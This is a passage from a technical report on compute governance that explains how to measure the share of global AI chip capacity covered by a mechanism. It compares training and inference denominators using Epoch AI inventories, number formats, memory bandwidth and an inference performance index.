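The most detailed public evidence on how a developer divides its compute is about OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, after devoting a larger share to R&D in 2024. OpenAI has reported that the power capacity of its data centres rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the later figure to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval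 of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The interval applies to the total but not to the even split, which is based on "reported figures" and has no published range. The total probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), including them might raise the total by about 25%, and by at most 50%. All of the added compute would be inference, so inference's share would rise from 50% to 60%, or to 67% at the upper limit.

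Applying OpenAI's split to all the world's chips would be a mistake. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute, including OpenAI, together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open models and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

Figures for other companies are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that inference made up 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business and 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. They also cite Nvidia's estimate of inference's share, which was 80% to 90%. These estimates all predate ChatGPT, and they describe cloud customers and products such as search, not a company that spends heavily on developing new models.

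R&D covers much more than the training run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share at three developers:

| Developer | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
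| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched that spending to models released about three months later. They took estimates of the operations used to train each model and converted them to dollars:

**cost = operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

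Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Within those ranges, a run of 10²⁴ operations on H800s could cost from about $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs to see how much the results varied.

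MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs account for 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves the rest of Hailuo's R&D in the denominator.

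These shares measure spending, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting leave chips idle. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The sample includes only three companies, and it is unclear how typical they are.

If final training runs took the same share of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 as in 2024, they would have used about 5% of its total compute in 2025, when R&D took about half. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two years, but it shows how little of a developer's annual compute may go to the runs that training thresholds usually apply to.

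Those runs are still important despite their low share. A developer needs a large cluster for weeks or months to complete one, and a mechanism that detected it could be valuable even if the chips did something else for the rest of the year. But the low share affects which R&D an authority should count. To slow the discovery of new methods, the authority has to consider all the compute used for experiments. A company that copies known methods can skip many of those experiments, so an authority worried about imitation should pay more attention to the size of the final run.

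### The objection that chips can change jobs

The main objection to using two denominators is that the same chips can do both training and inference. An H100 that trains a model this month can serve it next month. Developers also use inference to build models, for example in reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect, a company that develops methods for decentralised AI, also lists generating synthetic training data and evaluating models among these uses.

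Lennart Heim, who helped lead the 2024 paper on compute governance, expects the distinction between training and deployment to become "increasingly fuzzy". In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim gives the example of AlphaGo, which improved partly by playing Go against itself and so was training and operating at the same time. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes a similar loop for language models, in which a reasoning model generates data that improves the base model, and developers turn the better base model into a stronger reasoning model.

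Ord considers how far such a loop could go. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go system, used a large amount of inference to search possible moves. Its developers trained it to reproduce the results of the search without searching, then repeated the process. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol. If the same method worked for language models, inference capacity could drive rapid improvement. Ord is unsure whether it would work, and had not seen any company succeed with it by October 2025.

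The distinction is much easier to defend for pretraining a model from scratch than for improving an existing one. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, concedes that the H20 can help to improve and customise models, but argues that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. Measurements by Yan and colleagues partly support this, because an H20 did only about 11% as much work as an H800 in the training stage of reinforcement learning. But a developer with an open model to start from, or with some H800s for the updates, can use H20s effectively to generate attempts.

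The objection does rule out building a denominator by sorting chips into training and inference groups by their current use. The groups would soon be out of date, as the change in OpenAI's split between 2024 and 2025 shows. An operator could also evade a rule based on current use by moving a job to different chips.

The training and inference denominators both count every chip, but one weights each chip by its capacity for training and the other by its capacity for inference. The chips therefore don't need to be divided into two groups, and moving a chip between training and inference changes neither total.

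For the same reason, a report can show the two totals side by side but should not add them. In the two-million-chip example, the ungoverned H20s have about as much arithmetic speed as 150,000 H100s and about as much memory bandwidth as 1.2 million. Adding these to get 1.35 million would count every H20 twice. The owner also cannot use both capacities in full at once, because a chip cannot spend the same time on pretraining and on serving users.

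### A single blended weight

Readers who want a single figure can weight each chip by a combination of its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Because these have different units, they first have to divide each by the corresponding value for a reference chip, and the choice of reference chip changes the result.

Take the two-million-chip example again, with equal importance for arithmetic and bandwidth:

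| Method | Value of one H20, in H100s | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|
| Express both specifications relative to an H100, then average | 0.67 | 60% |
| Express both specifications relative to an H20, then average | 0.27 | 79% |
| Calculate the two coverage shares, then average them | 0.51 | 66% |

The 60% and 79% figures differ because they use different reference chips. Using the H100 as the reference means calculating how many H100s could replace an H20 that splits its time evenly between compute-bound and memory-bound work. Using the H20 means calculating how many H20s could replace an H100 that splits its time the same way. The second calculation gives far more H20s per H100, because H20s are so slow at the compute-bound half.

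Averaging the two coverage shares avoids this problem because it needs no reference chip, but the result can be anywhere from 46% to 87%, depending on the weight given to each share. OpenAI's even split between R&D and inference doesn't justify equal weights, because it divides compute by business purpose rather than by what limits the chip. The R&D half includes memory-bound work such as generating synthetic data, and the inference half includes prefill, which is usually compute-bound.

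A blended figure also hides information that a reader needs. A share of 66% could mean that a mechanism covers 66% of both kinds of capacity, or that it covers 87% of one but only 46% of the memory bandwidth, leaving most of that bandwidth ungoverned. If a law or treaty requires a single number, the best option is to average the two shares and publish both, along with the weight given to each.

### A third denominator for reinforcement learning

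Reinforcement learning has a better claim to its own denominator, because it is part of building a model but spends much of its time on inference. The natural weight would be the number of attempts a chip can generate in a given time. The experiments that compared H20s with H800s provide some values, which also work for the H100s in the two-million-chip example:

| Measurement | Work of one H20 relative to an H800 | Coverage share |
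|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, generating attempts | 0.95 | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues, maths tasks | 0.42 to 0.68 | 60% to 70% |
| Gao and colleagues, visual game at its most extreme | 0.18 | 85% |

The results cover most of the range between the bandwidth share of 46% and the arithmetic share of 87%, so choosing a different task could change a reinforcement-learning share by more than 30 percentage points even with the same chips. These weights describe only the generation of attempts, and including the updates to the model would bring the result closer to the arithmetic share.

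Counting operations instead of attempts would not solve the problem. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining because so much of reinforcement learning is inference, but they give two ranges for it, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, an operation in reinforcement learning would occupy a chip for 2.3 or 7 times as long, respectively, as an operation in pretraining. A denominator whose central assumption is this uncertain would be difficult to defend in a negotiation.

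For most purposes it is better to report the training and inference shares and treat them as rough limits for reinforcement learning. A third denominator makes sense when a rule applies specifically to reinforcement learning and the people writing it can agree on a standard task, model and output length for measuring chips.

### Matching the denominator to the purpose

Some policies have several purposes and need more than one coverage figure. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining compute thresholds for training, controls on access to inference, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. A government that adopted this plan could have high coverage for the training thresholds and low coverage for the inference controls, so it should calculate a figure for each.

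| Purpose of the mechanism | Denominator | Reason or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Detect or limit large pretraining runs | Training-relevant compute | Pretraining is mostly compute-bound. Even a small ungoverned share may be enough for a run. |
| Slow research into new training methods | Training-relevant compute, with the inference share beside it | Experiments may use far more compute than final runs, and some of them are inference. |
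| Limit reinforcement learning or the production of synthetic data | Both, reported separately | The balance between arithmetic and memory depends on the task. |
| Limit how many AI agents can run at once | Inference-relevant compute | Serving capacity sets the number of agents and how long each can reason. |
| Limit large-scale use of a stolen or open model | Inference-relevant compute | The user already has the weights and needs only the capacity to run them. |
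| Prevent a single dangerous use of an existing model | Neither is adequate | A few dozen ungoverned chips may be enough, so the authority needs other controls. |
| Compare the total AI capacity that two countries have outside a scheme | Both, reported separately | A country can have little arithmetic speed and a lot of memory bandwidth. |
| Check that no chips have gone missing | Number of chips | An inventory has to account for every chip, whatever its speed. |

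## Counting compute suited to large training runs

Building a training denominator, which weights each chip by its peak arithmetic speed, takes five steps:

1. List how many chips of each type the designers have sold.
2. Subtract the chips that owners have retired, and decide whether to count those they have not yet installed.
3. Choose a number format, such as 16-bit or 8-bit.
4. Use each chip's peak dense speed in that format to convert the inventory to H100-equivalents.
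5. Leave out chips that could not take part in a large training run.

### Estimating how many chips exist

The most detailed public inventory is Epoch AI's. As You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain, the estimates for Nvidia and AMD start from revenue:

**chips sold = AI chip revenue × one model's share of that revenue ÷ that model's average price**

Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of computing revenue for the year to January 2025. The H20 brought in about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion. At roughly $12,200 per chip, this implies sales of about 1.09 million H20s, close to analysts' estimate of 1 million for 2024.

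Price assumptions are a weak point in these estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's accounts attributes about $126 billion to those chips, which at $25,000 each would mean about 5 million GPUs. Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, partly because of Huang's statement, and arrived at 4.3 million, so the close match with his figure is not independent confirmation. For Blackwell, the model's estimate is 2.54 million GPUs, about 15% below the 3 million Huang disclosed.

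Estimates for other chip designers use different evidence. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI divides Broadcom's custom-chip revenue from Google by a modelled price. For Amazon, it counted about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two data centres, using satellite data and company statements, and assumed that these were about half of the total. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, which vary widely. Epoch AI uses about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000.

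The uncertainty therefore varies by chip. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 298,000 to 404,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 24,000 to 78,000 for Google's TPUv7. The Amazon rows have no interval, and the Huawei intervals should not be taken too literally, according to a note on those rows. These errors may not cancel out when many quarters are added up, because a wrong price can skew every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

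A wrong guess about which chip models a company bought can distort an estimate of its computing power more than a wrong chip count. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about TPUs, mainly to reflect a faster switch to new generations. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

The table adds up the rows of the January 2026 edition, which covers only part of the last quarter of 2025 for Nvidia and Google and none of it for AMD. The final column uses later figures for the full quarter from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

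| Designer | Chips sold (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of H100-equivalents | Share of Q4 2025 shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 63% | 66% |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 17% | 22% |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 10% | 5% |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei | 1.3 | 0.7 | 4% | 3% |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | 100% | 100% |

The figure for Amazon's shipments in that quarter fell from 388,000 H100-equivalents in the January edition to 221,000 in the later data. Anyone reusing the data should therefore record the edition as well as the date.

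Epoch AI has since added the Chinese designer Cambricon, but the inventory still excludes gaming GPUs, unsold stock and the custom chips that Broadcom makes for companies other than Google. It also counts sales of Nvidia's less powerful L40 as zero. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. If the missing chips are ungoverned, leaving them out makes coverage look higher than it is.

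### The latest total and its growth

The January 2026 edition implies a total of about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of June 2025. Computing power then grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, which would bring the total to about 33 million by mid-2026. This estimate is approximate because it combines two editions of the data. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that Blackwell chips made up half of the mid-2026 total. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, twice as many as in the second.

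The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 sales surged. An older figure of 3.3-fold a year covers the whole period since 2022, including that surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

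If total capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the past 12 months will provide 60% of it. A mechanism that reached every new chip would therefore cover about 60% of capacity after one year and 84% after two, even if nobody changed the older chips. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, coverage would reach only 33% and 56%. In practice, coverage would rise more slowly because no current proposal reaches every new chip.

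Rapid growth also makes it important to use the same date for the governed chips and the total. Dividing a mid-2026 count of governed chips by the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would make coverage appear to be about 1.65 times its true value.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's import data, which are based on where chips ended up rather than who owns them, put China's share since 2022 at about 10%.

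The ownership figure counts chips that companies based in China bought through official channels. In the January 2026 edition, these are mainly 708,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips and 378,000 of the chips Nvidia designed for China (the H20, H800 and A800). Together they come to about 1.09 million. The figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The import figure combines customs records with domestic production, so it can include foreign-owned chips in China and smuggled chips that passed through Chinese customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

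This route explains only part of the difference between 5% and 10%. At $25,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy 120,000 chips. At $37,000 per B200, it would buy about 81,000, equivalent to 205,000 H100s. Either amount is about 1% or less of what was sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The rest of the difference may come from other smuggling routes, from Chinese designers missing from the ownership data, and from errors in converting the value of imports into computing power. The periods also differ, because the import data run into 2026.

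ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a higher estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which also counts smuggled chips and access to Western cloud services. That would be 14% of the world total at the end of 2025 or 8% of the mid-2026 total. ChinaTalk checked this estimate by working back from how much AI China uses, and reached 2.8 million by assuming that 20% of China's installed chips are working at any moment. ChinaTalk's own range for that share is 10% to 30%, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, so the close agreement is weak support for the 2.7 million estimate.

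Counting known data centres instead of sales would probably miss more of China's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems.

The import data are the better starting point for a rule that applies to chips exported to or located in a country, while the ownership data suit a rule that applies to companies. A separate entry for smuggled Nvidia chips would count them twice in a worldwide denominator, because Nvidia's revenue already includes the original sale.

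### From chips sold to chips in use

AI chips typically last three to six years, according to You and colleagues, but Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. For now, this has little effect on its estimate of total computing power. If every chip stopped working after three years, the mid-2026 total would lose everything sold before mid-2023, which is about 640,000 of 33 million H100-equivalents, or 2%, in Epoch AI's data.

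Chip retirement would matter more if growth slowed. At steady growth of 1.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old would make up 30% of all capacity ever sold. An analyst should distinguish a chip that has stopped working from one that its first owner has replaced. A second-hand A100 may still be usable, and it belongs in the count until it breaks or its last owner scraps it.

Chips waiting for installation make a much larger difference. Designers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so the chips may not start running until weeks or months later. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if the delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. With the same delays and steady growth, about 26 million or 20 million of the 33 million sold by mid-2026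 would be operating.

The waiting chips cannot contribute to a training run today, but an owner could install them in time for one next year. A count made for a treaty that will last several years should therefore include them, while an estimate of what developers can train now should leave them out.

### Choosing a number format

The number format affects the result when one chip gains more than another from lower precision. Google's TPU v4, an older chip, is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, while the H100 is twice as fast:

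| Format | H100 (dense TFLOP/s) | TPU v4 (TFLOP/s) | TPU v4 in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989.5 | 275 | 0.28 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 275 | 0.14 |

The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speed hardly affects the world total. Google bought about 263,000 TPU v4s in the period that Epoch AI covers, and they count as 73,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits or 36,000 at 8 bits. Most newer chips double their speed at 8 bits, just as the H100 does, so their H100-equivalents stay about the same.

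"8-bit" can mean integer or floating-point arithmetic, and Epoch AI's H100-equivalent counts either. Training normally uses floating-point numbers because they can represent both very large and very small values. Nvidia's A100 has fast 8-bit arithmetic only for integers. Epoch AI's method counts an A100 as 0.32 H100s, but an A100 training at 16 bits is worth only 0.16 of an H100 training at 8 bits.

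The same problem affects estimates for China. Epoch AI takes the 8-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B from its integer rating and assumes that the 910C's 8-bit speed is likewise double its 16-bit speed. If developers train on these chips at 16 bits and on H100s at 8 bits, Huawei's total of 708,000 H100-equivalents falls by half. A careful count of training compute would therefore rate each chip by its speed in the fastest floating-point format that it supports and that developers are known to use for large runs.

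By that test, 8-bit arithmetic qualifies. DeepSeek used it for most of the heavy calculation in training V3, its large model from late 2024. It is less clear whether 4-bit arithmetic qualifies. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper by Nvidia researchers, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, with accuracy comparable to that of an 8-bit version. This is good evidence that 4-bit pretraining can work, but the model was much smaller than frontier models, and Nvidia sells the hardware. Developers of leading closed models rarely publish the formats they use, so it is hard to know how widely they use 4-bit training.

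Arithmetic may run no faster when a model is stored at 4 bits, as with DeepSeek's V4, so 4-bit storage alone does not justify giving weight to a chip's 4-bit speed. Even on chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic, training keeps some calculations at higher precision. If 80% of the work ran twice as fast and the rest did not speed up, the whole run would be only 1.67 times as fast.

Counting 4-bit speed would have a large effect on coverage. Nvidia's commonly quoted dense 4-bit speeds are about 10,000 TFLOP/s for a B200 and 15,000 for a B300 in the company's rack systems. Hopper chips have no 4-bit circuits. Suppose that every Blackwell chip in the January 2026 inventory carried a governance mechanism and no other chip did:

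| Speed used for Blackwell | One B200 in H100-equivalents | One B300 in H100-equivalents | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2.5 | 2.5 | 35% |
| 4-bit | 5.1 | 7.6 | 57% |

(Both rows count all other chips at their 8-bit weight. A few recent AMD chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, but including it would lower the 57% by less than one point.)

Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit speed would raise measured coverage by more than 20 percentage points, even if no chip gained a governance mechanism. For now, it is better to use 8-bit speed for the main figure and report the 4-bit result as a sensitivity test. The 4-bit figure should become the main one only if there is good evidence that developers use 4-bit formats for most of the arithmetic in large training runs.

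### Leaving out chips that cannot join a large run

Chips that cannot exchange data over fast links should not count, however fast they are individually.

Whether a chip counts should depend on what it can do rather than how its designer markets it. Epoch AI describes Google's TPU v4i as inference-only, and excluding it removes only about 2,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also classes the TPU v5e and v6e as inference-optimised, but they may still be able to train models. Excluding both would cut the January 2026 total by 2.6 million H100-equivalents, or 14%, so an analyst would need stronger evidence than the label to exclude them.

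A chip's present location is also a poor reason to exclude it, because its owner can move it to a larger site. Many sites are already large enough for a substantial run. Using Epoch AI's data on large clusters, Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that a typical AI data centre has around 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost five times the 21,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in six months.

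### Errors that raise or lower the result

The H100's sparse and dense speeds are especially easy to confuse because 1,979 TFLOP/s is both its sparse 16-bit speed and its dense 8-bit speed. Dividing a B200's dense 8-bit speed of about 5,000 TFLOP/s by the H100's sparse 8-bit speed of 3,958 TFLOP/s, instead of its dense 8-bit speed, gives 1.3 H100-equivalents rather than 2.5.

Counting chips at their peak speed overstates how much arithmetic they do in training. If chips achieve 30% of their peak, 33 million H100-equivalents do as much arithmetic as 9.9 million would at full speed. The coverage share stays the same if every chip type achieves the same percentage, but in training measurements by Yan and colleagues, the H20 fell further short of its peak than the H800. In the example of a million governed H100s and a million ungoverned H20s, valuing an H20 at the measured 11% of an H100, instead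 of the 15% based on peak speed, raises coverage from 87% to 90%.

| Error | Effect on total capacity | Effect on the coverage share |
|---|---|---|
| Using sparse speeds for some chips and dense speeds for others | Too high, because it doubles the weight of the chips with sparse speeds | Too high if those chips are governed, too low if they are ungoverned |
| Dividing other chips' dense speeds by the H100's sparse speed | Too low, because it halves the weight of every other chip | Too high if H100s are the governed chips, too low if they are the ungoverned ones |
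| Counting retired chips as working | Too high | Too low if the retired chips are ungoverned, as older chips usually are |
| Counting chips that are not yet installed as working | Too high | Too high if new chips are more likely to be governed |
| Treating peak speed as achieved speed | Too high | Too low if ungoverned chips fall further short of their peak, too high if governed chips do |

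## Counting compute suited to inference

An inference denominator uses the same inventory as a training denominator, with the same corrections for retired and uninstalled chips. Only the weight changes. Peak FLOP/s suits pretraining, but during decode a chip usually waits for its memory. An analyst can instead weight each chip by one of four measures:

- memory capacity
- memory bandwidth
- modelled throughput, an estimate from the chip's specifications of how much inference it could serve
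- measured throughput, the amount of inference it served in a test

These weights can give very different comparisons of two chips, even when both come from the same designer. The H200 is Nvidia's 2024 update of the H100, with the same arithmetic speed but more and faster memory. The GB300 is a newer Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked GPUs. The table uses commonly quoted specifications for one GPU of each kind, which anyone publishing a share should check against Nvidia's datasheets. The last row gives Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI), a form of modelled throughput. The final column assumes equal numbers of the two chips, with all of the GB300s and none of the H200s governed.

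| Weight | H200 | GB300 | GB300 relative to H200 | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 1.7 | 62.5% |
| Memory capacity | 141 GB | 288 GB | 2.0 | 67.1% |
| Dense 8-bit speed, for comparison | 1,979 TFLOP/s | about 5,000 TFLOP/s | 2.5 | 71.6% |
| Inference Performance Index | 1 | 8 | 8 | 88.9% |

Replacing arithmetic speed with an inference weight can therefore raise or lower the share. It falls by nine points when the weight is bandwidth and rises by 17 when the weight is the index. A figure described only as "coverage of inference compute" is ambiguous unless its author names the weight.

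### Memory capacity

Memory capacity determines how many models and conversations a group of chips can hold at once. It is easy to check, because designers publish it and it does not depend on software. The analyst needs only the number of chips sold with each amount of memory.

Weighting chips by memory capacity, though, undervalues those with a lot of memory, because a model's weights take up the same space whatever chip they are on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Quilici and colleagues. Stored at 4 bits each, the parameters would occupy 1.4 TB. A server with eight H200s has only 1.13 TB of memory, so an operator would need two servers, leaving about 54 GB free on each of the 16 chips. In a rack of 72 GB300s, the same weights take up 7% of the memory and leave about 269 GB free per chip. The GB300 has twice the H200's memory but, in this case, five times as much free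 memory. If the operator could spread the model over 72 H200s just as efficiently, the GB300 would have only 2.2 times as much free memory per chip.

A capacity total also leaves out the server's ordinary memory, where operators can keep part of the KV cache. Quilici and colleagues tested a B200 server with 196 coding agents running at once. The server retrieved 73% of the reusable input from the chips' own memory and nearly 20% more from its ordinary memory. Ordinary memory is much slower to access, so it should count only in part, but leaving it out understates what the server can do.

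Above all, capacity does not measure speed. A chip with a large, slow memory could hold many conversations and make every user wait.

### Memory bandwidth and Epoch AI's total

According to Epoch AI, the AI chips shipped worldwide since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million TB/s. Epoch AI calls this total a "rough proxy" for the world's capacity to serve AI models. The total has grown 4.1-fold a year, while arithmetic speed grew about 3.3-fold a year over a similar period.

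If the total covered the same 20.7 million chips as the January 2026 inventory, the average would be 3.4 TB/s per chip, almost exactly one H100's bandwidth. Matching dates is important because, at this rate of growth, a total one quarter out of date would be about 30% too low.

Epoch AI calculates total memory bandwidth by multiplying each quarter's shipments of a chip by its bandwidth. This requires more detailed sales data than calculating total training compute. Nvidia's accounts combine H100s and H200s, which have the same peak FLOP/s. But an H200 has 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory, so the bandwidth total depends on how many of each were sold.

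To separate the two chips, Epoch AI modelled the H200's share of these sales as an S-shaped curve. Evidence including market reports and company statements suggested that the share was about 5% in the second quarter of 2024, 55% in the fourth quarter and 85% in early 2025. Epoch AI generated many possible curves and gave more weight to those that better matched this evidence.

Counting H200s as H100s would understate total memory bandwidth only modestly. Epoch AI estimates that about 2 million H200s have been produced. If all of them had been sold, miscounting them would lower the total by 2.9 million TB/s, or 4%.

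Other chips also come in several versions. When Epoch AI varied its assumptions about which versions customers had bought, 90% of the results were between 68 and 75 million TB/s, with growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The figures for Huawei's Ascend chips and Amazon's Trainium chips rely on public reporting rather than full manufacturer specifications, so they are less certain than this narrow range suggests.

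HBM production could provide an independent check on the chip inventory. AI chips used more than 90% of HBM in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so an analyst could compare the memory in the inventoried chips with total HBM production. A large mismatch would suggest missing chips, unsold stock or a wrong assumption about memory per chip.

#### Chips that the HBM total misses

Some inference chips keep their data in memory built into the processor. An HBM total counts them as zero, however fast they are. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes a Groq inference chip that has no HBM but can move 150 TB/s. Epoch AI's total leaves out Groq and Cerebras, another designer of such chips.

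Adding the on-chip bandwidth of chips such as Groq's to the HBM total would overstate their inference capacity. At 150 TB/s, one Groq chip would count as about 45 H100s, but its on-chip memory holds only a tiny fraction of what an H100's HBM can, so an operator has to link many of them to run a large model. Until there is a better way to compare these chips, an analyst should list them separately and state how many there are.

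Bandwidth is also a poor measure for work that is not memory-bound. An H20 has 1.19 times the bandwidth of an H800, but in the visual game that Gao and colleagues tested, where prefill dominated, it did as little as 0.18 times the work. A single specification can't capture how much agents' hardware needs vary. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the arithmetic needed per unit of bandwidth or memory varies substantially between agents that do different jobs or use different models.

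### The Inference Performance Index

Modelled throughput combines several of a chip's specifications into an estimate of how it would perform a chosen task. Epoch AI introduced the IPI in November 2026 to make such estimates. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the IPI was built because inference performance can improve much more than one would expect from raw arithmetic speed.

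The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes the standard workload, in which each request comes with about 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache and the model processes about 1,000 new ones. Such a request might come from a coding agent that has read many files and just received another test result. The estimate depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, support for low-precision formats, memory capacity and bandwidth, and the speed of its links to other chips.

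A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, although the three specifications compared earlier differ by at most a factor of 2.5. Combining the specifications can account for much of the difference. In the Kimi K3 calculation, twice the memory and a larger linked group gave five times as much free space for conversations. The GB300's 4-bit arithmetic is also 7.6 times as fast as the H200's 8-bit arithmetic. These calculations are much simpler than Epoch AI's model and don't reproduce its result, but they show that a large gap is plausible.

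Counting 4-bit speed is easier to justify in an inference denominator than in a training one. Developers already release large models with weights stored at 4 bits, and Nvidia's benchmark results for the GB300 use 4-bit formats.

#### What the index assumes

Because cache size depends on the model, 262,000 tokens would take up about 0.23 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main cache and about 86 GB in Llama-3-70B's. A chip running the DeepSeek model might have memory for far more requests than its arithmetic units could handle, while one running the Llama model would run out of memory first. The relative value of two chips can therefore change with the model even if the number of tokens stays the same.

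The workload also assumes that the earlier tokens are always in the cache. If they were missing for one request in a hundred, the chip would have to process all 262,000 tokens again for that request. This would raise the average from 1,000 to about 3,600 tokens processed per request, which would favour chips with fast arithmetic.

The index describes what the hardware could do, so it does not account for the maturity of a chip's software or the efficiency of a particular model. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300's measured throughput was about half the modelled value.

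That result does not by itself invalidate a coverage share, because the share would stay the same if every chip reached half of its modelled throughput. But a measurement of the GB300 does not show how far other chips fall short. If the GB300 reached half of its modelled value and the H200 reached all of it, the table's 88.9% would drop to 80%. If the GB300 reached half and the H200 only a quarter, the share would rise to 94%. To check a coverage share, an analyst needs measurements of both the governed and the ungoverned chips.

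Epoch AI's earlier *Is a compute crunch coming* used a different workload. It modelled Kimi K2.6, an older open model, running on every GB200 and GB300, about 3.4 million chips at the end of 2025. Requests had 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens, each followed by 1,000 output tokens. This approach directly estimates how much work the world's chips could do with a given model, while the IPI is more convenient as a weight for comparing chip types.

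### How fast inference capacity has grown

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. Most of the growth in inference capacity came from Blackwell chips.

A governance mechanism added only to new chips would therefore reach inference capacity sooner. Chips sold in the year before mid-2026 provided 3.6 of every 4.6 units of inference capacity at that time. If all of these chips had carried the mechanism, it would have covered 78% of capacity as measured by the index (76% to 80% across the range of growth estimates) and 62% as measured by arithmetic speed.

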